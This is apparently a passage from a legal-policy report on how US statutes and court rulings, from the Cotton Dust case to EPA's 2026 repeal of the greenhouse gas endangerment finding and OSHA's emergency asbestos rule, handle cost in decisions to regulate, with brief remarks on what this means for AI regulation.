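Workers who breathe cotton dust for years can develop byssinosis, a lung disease whose severe form, brown lung, is irreversible and disabling. At least 35,000 current and retired American mill workers, or 1 in 12, had the most disabling form, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case. In 1978 OSHA set a limit for yarn manufacturing of 200 micrograms of fine dust per cubic meter of air, down from roughly 500. It expected the whole standard to cost the industry $656.5 million.

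OSHA had the dose-response evidence it had lacked for benzene. One study found that 25% of workers had at least the mildest grade of the disease at 500 micrograms, and that about 13% would have it at 200. Justice William Brennan, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, said it was difficult to imagine what more OSHA could have done to satisfy the Benzene ruling. Robert Bork, who later wrote the Vinyl Chloride decision as a judge, argued for the industry that the reduction in risk also had to be significant in light of its cost.

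Brennan used the dictionary definition of "feasible", which is "capable of being done". Congress had told OSHA to protect workers from material harm "to the extent feasible", so in his view Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and put workers' health first. If a cost-benefit test led to a limit of 1,000 micrograms and a feasibility test led to 500, the industry's reading would force OSHA to choose 1,000, and the word "feasible" would have no effect. He added that Congress says so when it wants an agency to compare costs and benefits, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allowed federal projects only if their benefits exceeded their estimated costs.

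Cost therefore plays no part in OSHA's decision whether to regulate a toxic material, though it still limits how strict the standard can be. OSHA had rejected a union proposal for 100 micrograms because the industry lacked the technology to meet it, and it set a looser limit of 750 for weaving partly because dust controls there might not work "even with massive expenditures". Brennan also suggested that if one respirator protected a worker as well as five would, OSHA might have to settle for one. Under such a cost-effectiveness test, the agency chooses the cheapest way to reach a goal without considering whether the goal is worth the money.

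The Court formally held only that the Act did not require a cost-benefit test. But Brennan also wrote that a standard based on a different balance from the one Congress struck would conflict with the Act, which implies that OSHA may not use such a test even if it wants to. The question mattered at once, because the Court had heard the case the day after Ronald Reagan became president. Reagan's Secretary of Labor asked the Court to return the rule to the department for reconsideration, and the Court refused. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations, took the stronger reading and held that "feasible" rules out weighing costs against benefits.

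The industry had warned that ignoring cost would misallocate the limited resources for worker safety. Brennan replied that this argument belonged with other parts of the Act, which may let OSHA compare costs and benefits when it chooses which hazards to address first. This answers only part of the objection, because setting priorities can put a large hazard ahead of a small one but doesn't stop OSHA, once it regulates a hazard, from requiring employers to spend heavily for the last small gain in safety.

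### "Unreasonable risk" and the asbestos ban

Brennan noted that Congress had used another phrase, "unreasonable risk", in other statutes to call for a general balancing of costs and benefits. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, a House committee explained that the commission would weigh the probability and gravity of an injury against a rule's effect on the product's usefulness, price and availability.

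Congress used the same phrase in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let EPA restrict a chemical if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. EPA then had to choose the "least burdensome" measures that gave adequate protection. Cost therefore counted both in the decision to regulate and in the choice of measures.

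In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA used this power to ban almost all asbestos products in stages. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer but objected to how EPA had weighed the danger against the cost.

EPA estimated that its asbestos ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if future benefits were discounted. That is about $2 million to $5 million a life, but the cost varied widely between products. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save three lives, or $43 million to $76 million each. Judge Jerry Smith noted that more than a dozen Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks over the same 13 years, about twice the number that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof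 coatings would together save.

The court also faulted EPA's method. EPA had compared a complete ban with no new regulation. Smith held that it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, worked out the costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter one only after showing why the milder one was inadequate. EPA also had to consider what people would use in place of asbestos. Evidence suggested that cars with asbestos-free brake linings might stop less well and cause more road deaths, and that builders might replace asbestos pipe with plastic pipe made from vinyl chloride, another carcinogen. Except in close cases, EPA could not justify an expensive ban by pointing to further benefits that it had not quantified.

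It was sensible to require a comparison of substitutes, since a ban can do harm if the replacement is worse. The duty to evaluate every milder option was much harder to meet, because an agency had to study each one separately and a company could challenge any of those studies in court. EPA would have had a reasonable case if the judges had looked only at the average cost per life saved. EPA did not use this general power against another chemical until Congress rewrote the law 25 years later.

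### Congress takes cost out of the trigger

In June 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act with bipartisan support. It kept the "unreasonable risk" standard but required EPA to decide whether a chemical meets it "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must issue a rule that removes that risk. When choosing among possible rules, EPA must consider, as far as practicable, the chemical's benefits and the likely economic consequences. It may exempt critical uses that have no safer substitute.

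The amendment left EPA to decide what makes a risk unreasonable without considering cost, and EPA uses benchmarks to do so. In its evaluations, it generally compares workers' lifetime cancer risk with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000, though it says this is not a bright line. That benchmark is ten times stricter than the 1 in 1,000 risk that OSHA treats as clearly significant.

Asbestos was among the first chemicals EPA evaluated under the new law. In December 2020 it found that chrysotile, the only type still imported, presented an unreasonable risk, and in March 2024 it banned the remaining uses. Cost affected the timetable, with some chlorine manufacturers getting up to 12 years to convert their plants. The ban came almost eight years after the law passed, even though the law kept cost out of the decision on whether the risk was unreasonable.

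### When a health-based statute is silent about cost

Congress sometimes says nothing about cost. The Clean Air Act, for example, tells EPA to set national air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1980 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case brought by the lead industry, that EPA could not consider cost when setting these standards. EPA tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles in 1997, and trucking companies, other businesses and three states challenged the new standards in court.

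EPA already had standards for both pollutants, so the only question was how strict they should be. But a standard also triggers further controls, because areas that exceed it have to cut emissions.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that EPA could not consider cost when setting national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress had expressly told EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, including those on new factories and the timing of car standards, and he would not read the same permission into a section that lacked it. Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", he wrote, so he required a clear statement before letting cost affect the standards on which most of the Act's other requirements depend.

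The challengers made a good argument that a very strict standard could itself harm health, because it might close whole industries and impoverish their workers, and poverty makes people ill. Scalia agreed that this was "unquestionably true", but said Congress had known it and dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, for example by letting EPA extend a plant's deadline if keeping the plant open was essential to public health.

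Justice Stephen Breyer disagreed with the presumption. He thought that, other things being equal, judges should read a statute's silence on cost as permitting agencies to consider it, so that regulators could direct money to where it would save the most lives. He still joined the judgment because the history of this provision showed that Congress had meant to exclude cost.

When no level of a pollutant is known to be safe, EPA must explain why it chose one limit and not a lower one, and it cannot give the most obvious reason, cost. Judge Stephen Williams had pressed this point when the case was in the D.C. Circuit, comparing the standard to an order to pick "big guys" by height and weight with no cut-off for either. Excluding cost also gives officials a motive to present a policy choice as a scientific one. *Run Over by American Trucking Part I* (Oren 1999) quotes EPA's administrator, Carol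 Browner, saying of the ozone and particle standards in December 1996 that "the real question is one of judgment". Three months later she said, "I think it is a question of science."

Even so, Oren doubted that considering cost would help, because it would complicate an already difficult analysis and arguably conflict with the goal of protecting health. The Supreme Court dealt with Williams's objection by holding that Congress need not specify exactly how much harm is too much.

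Eight years after *Whitman*, the Court reached the opposite conclusion about a statute that was silent on cost. The Clean Water Act requires power plants' cooling-water intakes to use the "best technology available" for minimizing environmental harm, such as the killing of fish. EPA had declined to require every large existing plant to use closed-cycle cooling, which would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the measures it chose. In *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009), Scalia wrote that EPA could compare costs with benefits but did not have to. The ruling deferred to EPA's reading of an ambiguous phrase. The Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges would now have to settle such a question themselves.

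*Entergy* fits well with the presumption in favor of considering cost that Sunstein traces to the Benzene case, but *Whitman* is hard to reconcile with it because the Court there required a clear statement before the agency could consider cost.

### "Appropriate and necessary"

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants from major sources other than power plants without any finding of risk. Congress expected other programs, such as the one on acid rain, to reduce power plants' toxic emissions too. So it told EPA to study the danger that would remain and to regulate the plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

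EPA made that finding in 2000 and again in 2012, when it issued limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from plants burning coal and oil. Mercury builds up in fish and can damage the developing brains of children whose mothers eat the fish. EPA based the finding on the danger and the availability of controls, and treated cost as irrelevant at that stage.

EPA did estimate the costs and benefits, as the White House requires for larger rules. The limits would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year and produce $4 million to $6 million a year in direct benefits that EPA could quantify, according to *Environmental Law Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review. The cost was therefore at least 1,600 times those benefits. But the equipment that captures toxic metals also captures fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. Including the benefits of reducing those particles, EPA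 estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year, roughly four to nine times the cost.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that EPA should have considered cost before making its "appropriate and necessary" finding. Scalia, who had also written *Whitman*, called "appropriate" a broad term that covers all relevant factors. He thought it irrational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in health benefits. *Whitman* did not apply, he said, because "requisite to protect the public health" refers to a single factor and "appropriate and necessary" does not. EPA could choose how to weigh cost and did not need to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage. The Court did not decide whether side benefits count, since EPA had not relied on them for the finding.

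Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that EPA had to consider cost at some point but thought it had done so. After the finding, EPA divided plants into categories and set minimum limits for each based on what the best-performing 12% of existing plants already achieved, so the limits reflected technology that companies had found affordable. EPA had to weigh cost explicitly before setting stricter limits. Kagan also argued that EPA could not know what its limits would cost until it had designed them.

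Scalia compared EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price, because he plans to think about it later when choosing the sound system. Kagan compared it to a driver who decides to replace worn brake pads, knowing from experience that she will have time to shop around. Her comparison better describes most regulation of known poisons. But the finding committed EPA to regulate, and the minimum limits applied even to plants where meeting them would be expensive, so nobody could be sure at that stage that later steps would keep the cost in proportion.

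### What became of the finding

The ruling came ten weeks after the compliance deadline for most plants, though many had a one-year extension. The D.C. Circuit left the limits in force while EPA reconsidered the finding. EPA has now answered the same question six times: yes in 2000, no in 2005, yes in 2012 and 2016, no in 2020 and yes in 2023. A court threw out the 2005 reversal because EPA had not followed the procedure for removing an industry from its list.

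The 2020 finding compared the compliance cost mainly with the few direct benefits that EPA could put a dollar value on. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) rejected that method because it gave too little weight to harms that nobody could quantify and to the people most exposed, such as families who live on fish they catch. EPA instead weighed all the advantages and disadvantages together, then ran a formal cost-benefit analysis as a separate check. It concluded under both methods that the rule was justified, but conceded that "reasonable people, and different decision-makers, can arrive at different conclusions" when weighing all the factors together.

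EPA also looked back at the rule's actual cost. The $9.6 billion forecast was probably a significant overestimate, since companies had installed fewer controls than expected and paid less for them.

By then most of the industry no longer wanted the limits removed. E&E News' *EPA undoes Trump-era power plant rollback* reported that the 2020 decision had drawn opposition from industry and environmental groups, and that power companies had kept complying. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by local governments, supported restoring the finding, saying the sector had already spent $18 billion to meet the rule and wanted certainty.

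In 2024 EPA tightened some of the limits, including the one on filterable particles, its stand-in for toxic metals other than mercury. In February 2026 it undid those changes but kept the 2012 limits. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) states that the agency was not reconsidering the 2023 finding. The dispute was over a different provision, which tells EPA to review its limits every eight years and revise them "as necessary". EPA cited *Michigan* for the view that "necessary" also calls for considering cost. It estimated that cancer risk from coal plants was at most 0.3 in a million, and said that cost should carry more weight when the remaining risk is below 1 in a million.

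The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026) points out that EPA also considered cost in 2024 and also claimed to be following *Michigan*. The ruling requires an agency to consider cost but does not specify how much is too much. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court, according to a filing published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group. EPA went further in 2026 on greenhouse gases, arguing that cost belongs even in an endangerment finding.

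### The dispute over timing

The best argument for counting cost in the decision to regulate is that regulators and companies have limited money and attention. In the clearest example, asbestos pipe, preventing one death would cost $43 million or more. If the same money could prevent several deaths elsewhere, spending it this way means more people die. Considering cost only after the decision to regulate may not solve the problem, because some statutes then require the agency to impose strict limits.

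One argument against comparing costs and benefits early is that the comparison favors whatever is easiest to price. The cost of a filter appears in a catalog, while the value of preventing an illness depends on studies that may not exist. EPA's estimate of $4 million to $6 million in benefits from reducing mercury covered only lost IQ points among children whose mothers ate freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. In a strict comparison, every other harm from the toxic emissions counted as zero.

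Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and has a 10% chance of preventing $1 billion a year in harm, but otherwise prevents none. Its expected benefit is $100 million a year, twice its cost. An agency that may count only the benefits it can prove would count none and could not issue the rule. This problem would be common for hazards with no history of accidents, including those people fear from AI.

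The two cases suggest that the kind of cost comparison matters at least as much as when it is made. *Michigan* required a rough weighing that could include harms not valued in dollars, and EPA supplied one within a year. The asbestos ruling required numbers for every alternative, and EPA gave up. The 2016 amendment requires neither comparison when EPA decides whether to regulate, so EPA will sometimes have to regulate a risk that is expensive to remove.

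| Statute | Trigger words | Role of cost | Deciding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, toxic materials | "Reasonably necessary or appropriate", read to require a significant risk | None in the trigger; limits can't go beyond what is feasible | Cotton Dust (1981) |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 to 2016 | "Unreasonable risk" | Part of the trigger, and EPA had to use the least burdensome remedy | *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991) |
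| Toxic Substances Control Act, since 2016 | "Unreasonable risk", decided "without consideration of costs" | Barred from the trigger; considered in choosing the remedy | None; Congress changed the text |
| Clean Air Act, air quality standards | "Requisite to protect the public health" | Barred in setting the standard; considered in carrying it out | *Whitman* (2001) |
| Clean Air Act, toxic emissions from power plants | "Appropriate and necessary" | Required in the trigger, by a method EPA chooses | *Michigan* (2015) |

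## 2007 to 2026: the greenhouse gas endangerment finding and its repeal

In February 2026, EPA repealed the 2009 finding that obliged it to limit greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. EPA argued, among other reasons, that it should have weighed cost before making the finding, as the Supreme Court required for power plants in *Michigan*. But the Clean Air Act's wording for vehicles is different, and the Court ruled in 2007 on what EPA may consider under that wording.

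### How the vehicle trigger works

Section 202(a) of the Act requires EPA's Administrator to set standards for emissions from new motor vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgment, "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. Congress adopted this precautionary wording in 1977, after *Ethyl*. In 2009 EPA split the judgment into two questions: whether the pollution in the air, whatever its source, endangers public health or welfare, and if so, whether new vehicles contribute to it.

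If the Administrator answers yes to both questions, the word "shall" in the section requires EPA to regulate. EPA still has considerable discretion over how strict the standards are. It must give manufacturers time to develop the technology, and it considers their compliance costs within that time.

### Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999 a group of private organizations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act did not authorize it to address global climate change. It added that even if the Act did, rules for vehicles would be unwise while the science was still developing and the administration preferred other strategies. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in 2007 they won five to four in the Supreme Court. Justice Stevens, who had written the leading Benzene opinion 27 years earlier, wrote for the majority.

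To have the right to sue, the states first had to show that regulation would help remedy their injury. EPA argued that American vehicles contributed too little to global warming for limits on their emissions to help Massachusetts. Stevens answered that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. American transportation emitted more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, which he called "a meaningful contribution" by any standard.

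Stevens then held that greenhouse gases fit easily within the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. EPA had cited a 2000 ruling in which the Court refused to let FDA regulate tobacco without clearer authority from Congress. He saw no such problem with regulating emissions, because it would not lead to extreme measures and EPA could consider cost and technology when designing the standards.

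The Court rejected EPA's policy reasons for waiting because they had nothing to do with the scientific judgment the statute required, which was whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. The Administrator could decline to act only by finding that they do not, or by reasonably explaining why EPA could not or would not decide. Scientific uncertainty would be a sufficient explanation only if it was so profound that EPA could not reach a reasoned judgment.

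Stevens had put a much heavier burden on OSHA in 1980, but under a different statute. A duty to act on what "may reasonably be anticipated" can cover a danger that nobody has yet proved.

Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in dissent that Congress had specified what the Administrator must do after making a judgment, but not when to make one. He argued that the Administrator could therefore put it off for policy reasons. The majority rejected EPA's policy reasons but set no deadline. That December, EPA officials emailed a draft endangerment finding to the White House. The New York Times reported in 2008 that White House officials had declined to open it.

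### The evidence in 2009

EPA made the finding two years later, under a new president. It relied on published assessments rather than doing its own climate research. Those assessments, by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US government's climate research program and the National Research Council, had already reviewed thousands of studies.

The assessments gave EPA three lines of evidence that people were causing most of the recent warming: the physics of how the gases trap heat, records of past climate suggesting that the recent warming was unusual, and computer models that reproduced the warming only when researchers included human emissions. EPA expected public health to suffer from more intense heat waves, worse smog, and more harm from storms and floods. It expected public welfare to suffer from rising seas and damage to water supplies, farms, forests and wildlife. Many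 of these harms lay decades ahead, and EPA judged them by their likelihood and severity together, as Judge Wright had done in *Ethyl*.

EPA treated six gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, as a single pollutant because they last a long time, warm the planet in the same way, and spread evenly through the atmosphere, so a ton of any one gas has the same effect wherever it is emitted.

The vehicles covered by section 202(a) emitted about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases and about 23% of the American total, and EPA concluded that this was enough to count as contributing to the pollution. It noted that the vehicles emitted more than any foreign country except China, Russia and India, and that almost every source of a global pollutant is small compared with the total. If each source could escape regulation for that reason, nobody would reduce the harm.

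### A finding without a number

Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012 in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA*. The challengers objected that EPA had never specified the temperature or concentration of gases at which climate change becomes dangerous, but the court held that the agency did not have to. Relying on *Ethyl*, the court reasoned that a single minimum threshold would not fit a test that considers probability and severity together.

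They also approved EPA's use of the scientific assessments and held that policy questions, such as how well people might adapt to a warmer climate, did not bear on the finding.

The lack of a number made the finding easier to defend, since challengers had no cut-off to attack. It also gave a later Administrator more freedom, because EPA had published no figure for the smallest contribution worth regulating. OSHA, by contrast, would have to explain why it was abandoning its one-in-a-thousand benchmark.

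The Supreme Court declined to review the vehicle finding, leaving it in place. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), it reviewed EPA's view that once the agency regulated greenhouse gases from cars, the Act automatically required permits for large stationary sources of those gases. This was the permit program that had nearly covered a school boiler in *Alabama Power*, and offices and hotels can emit enough carbon dioxide to exceed its thresholds. The Court refused to let EPA expand the program that far without clear authorization from Congress, but it let EPA control greenhouse gases at plants that already needed permits for other pollutants.

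### Why EPA stopped arguing about the science

When EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it argued, among other things, that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. It based this argument largely on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited. The National Academies of Sciences sent EPA a report reaching the opposite conclusion, and 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a federal court declared in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees by failing to hold open meetings, make records public or balance the group's membership.

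EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule, writing that the Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science but did not rely on them. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, a critical analysis from the same Harvard program, think EPA probably saw the argument as too vulnerable in court.

A repeal based on a legal argument could also be harder to reverse. If EPA had repealed the finding on the evidence, the next administration could have reviewed the evidence and restored it. But if the courts agree that the Act does not cover these emissions, only Congress can change that, because since *Loper Bright* a later Administrator could not simply choose another reading.

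### Only local or regional pollution

EPA now reads section 202(a) to cover only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog and soot harm those who breathe them. Carbon dioxide from a tailpipe does harm by mixing into the whole atmosphere, warming it and changing the weather, and EPA considers that chain of causes too long and uncertain. EPA also notes that other sections of the Act provide for considering international emissions where Congress wanted the agency to do so.

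EPA also argues that its old reading had no limits, because it would let the agency regulate water vapor, a greenhouse gas that car exhaust contains in large amounts. EPA thinks this would give it so much discretion that Congress might have delegated too much power to it. Justice Stevens raised a similar concern about OSHA's power over carcinogens in 1980.

One weakness of the water vapor example is that vapor from exhaust falls as rain within days and does not build up as carbon dioxide does, so EPA could conclude that vehicles do not add meaningfully to the amount in the atmosphere. The statutory text is a bigger problem for EPA, because Section 202(a) does not mention local or regional exposure and the Act's definition of welfare expressly includes effects on climate. EPA says that by "climate" Congress meant only local weather patterns.

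The 2007 ruling is the greatest obstacle to the repeal. EPA had said in 2003 that climate change was not air pollution, and the Court held that the text of the Act ruled out that reading. EPA responds that the Court interpreted only the general definition of "air pollutant", and that the 2014 ruling lets the term have a narrower meaning in particular sections. Kranz and colleagues reply that the Court expressly held that EPA could regulate these gases from new motor vehicles, and that the 2014 case concerned a different program. A lower court would have great difficulty accepting EPA's argument.

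### How much one source must contribute

EPA's next argument is stronger. In 2009 it asked whether greenhouse gases from all sources endanger the public and whether vehicles add to them. It now says it should have asked whether emissions from new US vehicles endanger the public by themselves. Based on its modeling, EPA projected that US vehicles would account for 7% of the growth in global emissions by 2100, and would add 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimeters of sea-level rise. EPA calls these effects de minimis.

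EPA's best argument begins with the word "contribute", which must have some lower limit. Otherwise a single delivery van would contribute to climate change, and EPA would have to regulate a class of vehicles no matter how little it emitted. *Ethyl* required lead from gasoline to add a significant amount to people's total exposure. Leventhal's de minimis presumption from 1979 also supports ignoring trivial contributions.

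But that presumption puts the burden of proof on the agency, and 7% of a worldwide increase is hard to call trivial. Stevens had called a share of just over 6% meaningful, though his figure covered one year's carbon dioxide from the whole transportation sector. Congress could also have limited section 202(a) to sources that contribute "significantly" to dangerous pollution, as it did in the section on power plants and factories.

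EPA's temperature figure seems tiny partly because EPA compares it with natural variation or with total global warming. But 81 sources of that size would together add about 3°C. None of them alone would endanger the public under EPA's new test, so EPA would have no duty to regulate any of them.

Suppose 50 industries each cause 2% of a harm that costs the world $1 trillion a year. If an agency asks whether the total harm is dangerous and whether each industry adds to it, it will regulate all 50. If it regulates only industries that cause at least 5% of the harm, it will regulate none, although each does $20 billion of damage a year. If it then groups three of the industries into one category, that category causes 6% and the agency must act, even though the harm is the same.

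EPA's new approach divides a shared harm by industry, country, and year. It focuses on what one category of American sources emits in a year. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so each year's emissions add to what is already there. Kranz and colleagues note that EPA had relied on this fact as recently as 2024 to explain why every ton matters. A developer can make an argument like EPA's new one by comparing an AI model only with the models already available.

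An industry's small share of emissions can still be a good reason not to regulate it. If cutting those emissions costs $30 billion a year and prevents $20 billion of damage, the money is better spent elsewhere. But that argument is about cost, which the 2007 ruling left to the later decision about how strict the standards should be.

### Cost and futility

EPA now treats the endangerment finding and the setting of standards as one decision. It argues that because the finding obliges it to set standards, it must consider their cost and effect before making the finding. It cites *Michigan* and says that the costs of regulation are "certain and immense" while the benefits are uncertain and de minimis. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026), EPA claims that the repeal will save taxpayers over $1.3 trillion.

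The logic resembles Scalia's Ferrari comparison, in that it is odd to require officials to commit to a program without letting them ask whether it will do any good. EPA adds that Congress spelled out separate steps in other environmental statutes when it wanted an agency to proceed in stages.

The critics reply that *Michigan* concerned the words "appropriate and necessary", which call for a broad judgment, whereas "endanger" refers to harm. The 2007 majority also rejected a closely related argument when it held that EPA could not refuse a finding on the ground that regulating vehicles would be an inefficient, piecemeal way to address climate change. The older approach still leaves room for cost, because EPA can respond to high costs by setting weaker standards or allowing more time.

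As a fallback, EPA argues that the standards' futility is enough reason to repeal them even if the endangerment finding survives. To win on that ground, it must explain why a provision under which the Administrator "shall" regulate does not require futile standards. Challengers also say the modeling behind the futility argument appeared only in the final rule, so the public had no chance to comment on it.

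### Whether Congress spoke clearly

EPA's remaining argument, under the major questions doctrine, is that regulating the climate through cars is a matter of vast economic and political significance that Congress never clearly assigned to the agency. EPA relies mainly on *West Virginia v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2022 that the agency could not make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources. EPA says pushing the country toward electric cars is the same kind of step. It adds that Congress has preferred subsidies to mandates and in 2025 voted down California's stricter vehicle rules.

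Kranz and colleagues answer that the *West Virginia* ruling was about how EPA regulated power plants and left its authority over greenhouse gases intact. In 2014 the Court described greenhouse gas standards for cars as a "modest step". Congress has also legislated on the assumption that EPA has this power, tying its charge on methane from oil and gas operations to EPA's methane rules.

This argument probably has the best chance in the Supreme Court, though the 2007 majority rejected an early version of it. All five justices in that majority have since left the Court. In a 2026 case about tariffs, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, in an opinion no other justice joined, that the 2014 ruling had excluded greenhouse gases from the term "air pollutant". Kranz and colleagues think he misread that ruling. The D.C. Circuit must still follow the 2007 decision, so EPA needs either to persuade that court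 that the decision was narrower than it seems or to get the Supreme Court to overrule it.

### The lawsuits

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on February 18, 2026, the day EPA published the repeal. A coalition of 24 states, with several cities and counties, sued in March, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Another 25 states asked to join the case on EPA's side. The D.C. Circuit is hearing the challenges together.

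The challengers at first tried to delay the case. In April they petitioned EPA to reconsider the repeal and take comments on its modeling, and asked the court to wait for EPA's answer. Eighteen young people who had sued separately wanted the court to suspend the repeal immediately.

On October 5 the court refused both requests, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It found that the young people had not met the stringent test for suspending a rule, left a dispute over missing documents to the judges who will decide the case, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their main briefs. The order does not indicate who is likely to win. The repeal stays in force in the meantime, and a ruling before 2027 looks very unlikely.

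### A duty that officials can avoid

EPA issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010, 11 years after the 1999 petition. Much of the delay came from the mandatory trigger, which required EPA to regulate the gases once it found them dangerous. An Administrator who believed they were dangerous but did not want to regulate them could avoid doing so only by denying that EPA had the power or by not making a finding.

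The same link let EPA remove every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks by withdrawing one finding, without having to show that each standard was too strict. Congress could make this harder by setting a deadline for the decision or by listing the hazard in the statute, as it did for toxic air pollutants. It could also give an agency the power to regulate without the duty, which would remove the incentive to deny a danger. But the agency may then leave the power unused, as EPA did with its general authority over toxic chemicals for 25 years after the asbestos ruling.

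Giving up a regulatory power can also hurt the regulated industry. Kranz and colleagues report that companies and trade associations largely did not ask EPA to repeal the finding, and that many worried about lawsuits and state laws. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked federal nuisance suits over power plants' carbon dioxide emissions because Congress had given EPA the authority to regulate them. Oil companies now want protection from suits under state law and have asked the Court to stop one in which Boulder, Colorado, seeks billions of dollars in climate damages.

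The Justice Department supports the oil companies. It argues that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the primary regulator of these emissions and that state judges would become "super EPAs". Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, describes the tension between this argument and EPA's claim that it has no such power over vehicles. The department addressed the repeal in a footnote to its brief, noting that EPA had not withdrawn its finding for power plants. By August 2026, EPA's plan to repeal the power plant rules had been under White House review for more than three months. The Court had by then scheduled the Boulder argument for October 5.

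## 1984 to 2025: emergency rules and the demand for clear authority from Congress

EPA claims that Congress never clearly gave it power over greenhouse gases from cars, relying on cases in which the size of the danger made little difference. The clearest example concerned a COVID-19 rule that OSHA issued in 2021 under an emergency power. Before 2021, OSHA had not used that power for more than 37 years, after a court threw out its emergency rule on asbestos.

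### Grave danger

OSHA usually takes years to issue a standard, but its statute also provides a faster route. OSHA must issue an emergency temporary standard, without public comment beforehand, if it determines that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication and serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which OSHA is supposed to finish within six months.

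Congress did not define "grave danger", and the courts have given little guidance beyond treating it as more than a significant risk. They mostly let OSHA decide how grave a danger must be.

The necessity requirement can be just as hard to meet. In 2006 two unions asked for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavoring for microwave popcorn that researchers had linked to a severe lung disease. OSHA later told GAO that it might have been able to show a grave danger but would have struggled to show that a rule was necessary, because food companies were already reducing or removing the chemical. Voluntary safeguards by AI developers could similarly weaken the case for an emergency rule.

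By November 2021 OSHA had issued 11 emergency standards, and courts had blocked or struck down four entirely and one in part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2021).

### Eighty lives in six months

In November 1983 OSHA used its emergency power to cut the limit for asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibers per cubic centimeter to 0.5. It had no new studies, only a new quantitative risk assessment based on 11 existing ones. The assessment implied that the lower limit would save 64 lives per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career. OSHA claimed that the emergency rule would save at least 80 lives among about 375,000 workers in the six months it could last.

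Asbestos manufacturers sued and won in the Fifth Circuit in *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1984). Judge E. Grady Jolly still accepted much of OSHA's case. He held that the agency could act without new information and was "not prepared to say" that 80 deaths did not amount to a grave danger.

But he doubted that the rule would save 80 people. OSHA expected 57 of the 80 to be drywall construction workers, but its own exposure data showed that about 75% of workers in that industry already breathed less asbestos than the new limit allowed. Leaving out those already under the limit reduced the total to about 40.

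Jolly also distrusted converting risk over a career into risk over six months. Researchers had mostly studied people with long exposure, and six months is one-ninetieth of a 45-year career, so applying their results to so short a period magnified the uncertainty. He did not object to risk assessment as evidence, but he thought courts could accept it more readily after the public had a chance to criticize it. An emergency rule skips that step.

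OSHA also failed to show that the rule was necessary. It conceded that most employers would comply by handing out respirators, which existing rules already required for many of these workers. OSHA argued that it could not enforce those rules on construction sites without air measurements. Jolly replied that fear of losing an enforcement case hardly justified using the "most dramatic weapon in OSHA's enforcement arsenal".

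The court counted only the harm that the rule would prevent during its six-month life, which would make it hard to justify an emergency rule against rare disasters. If an AI model added a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people, the expected toll over six months would be five deaths. Jolly left open whether a toll well below 80 could be grave. If Congress wanted an AI regulator to have emergency powers, it would need to specify whether a small chance of an enormous loss is enough to use them.

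### The vaccine-or-test rule

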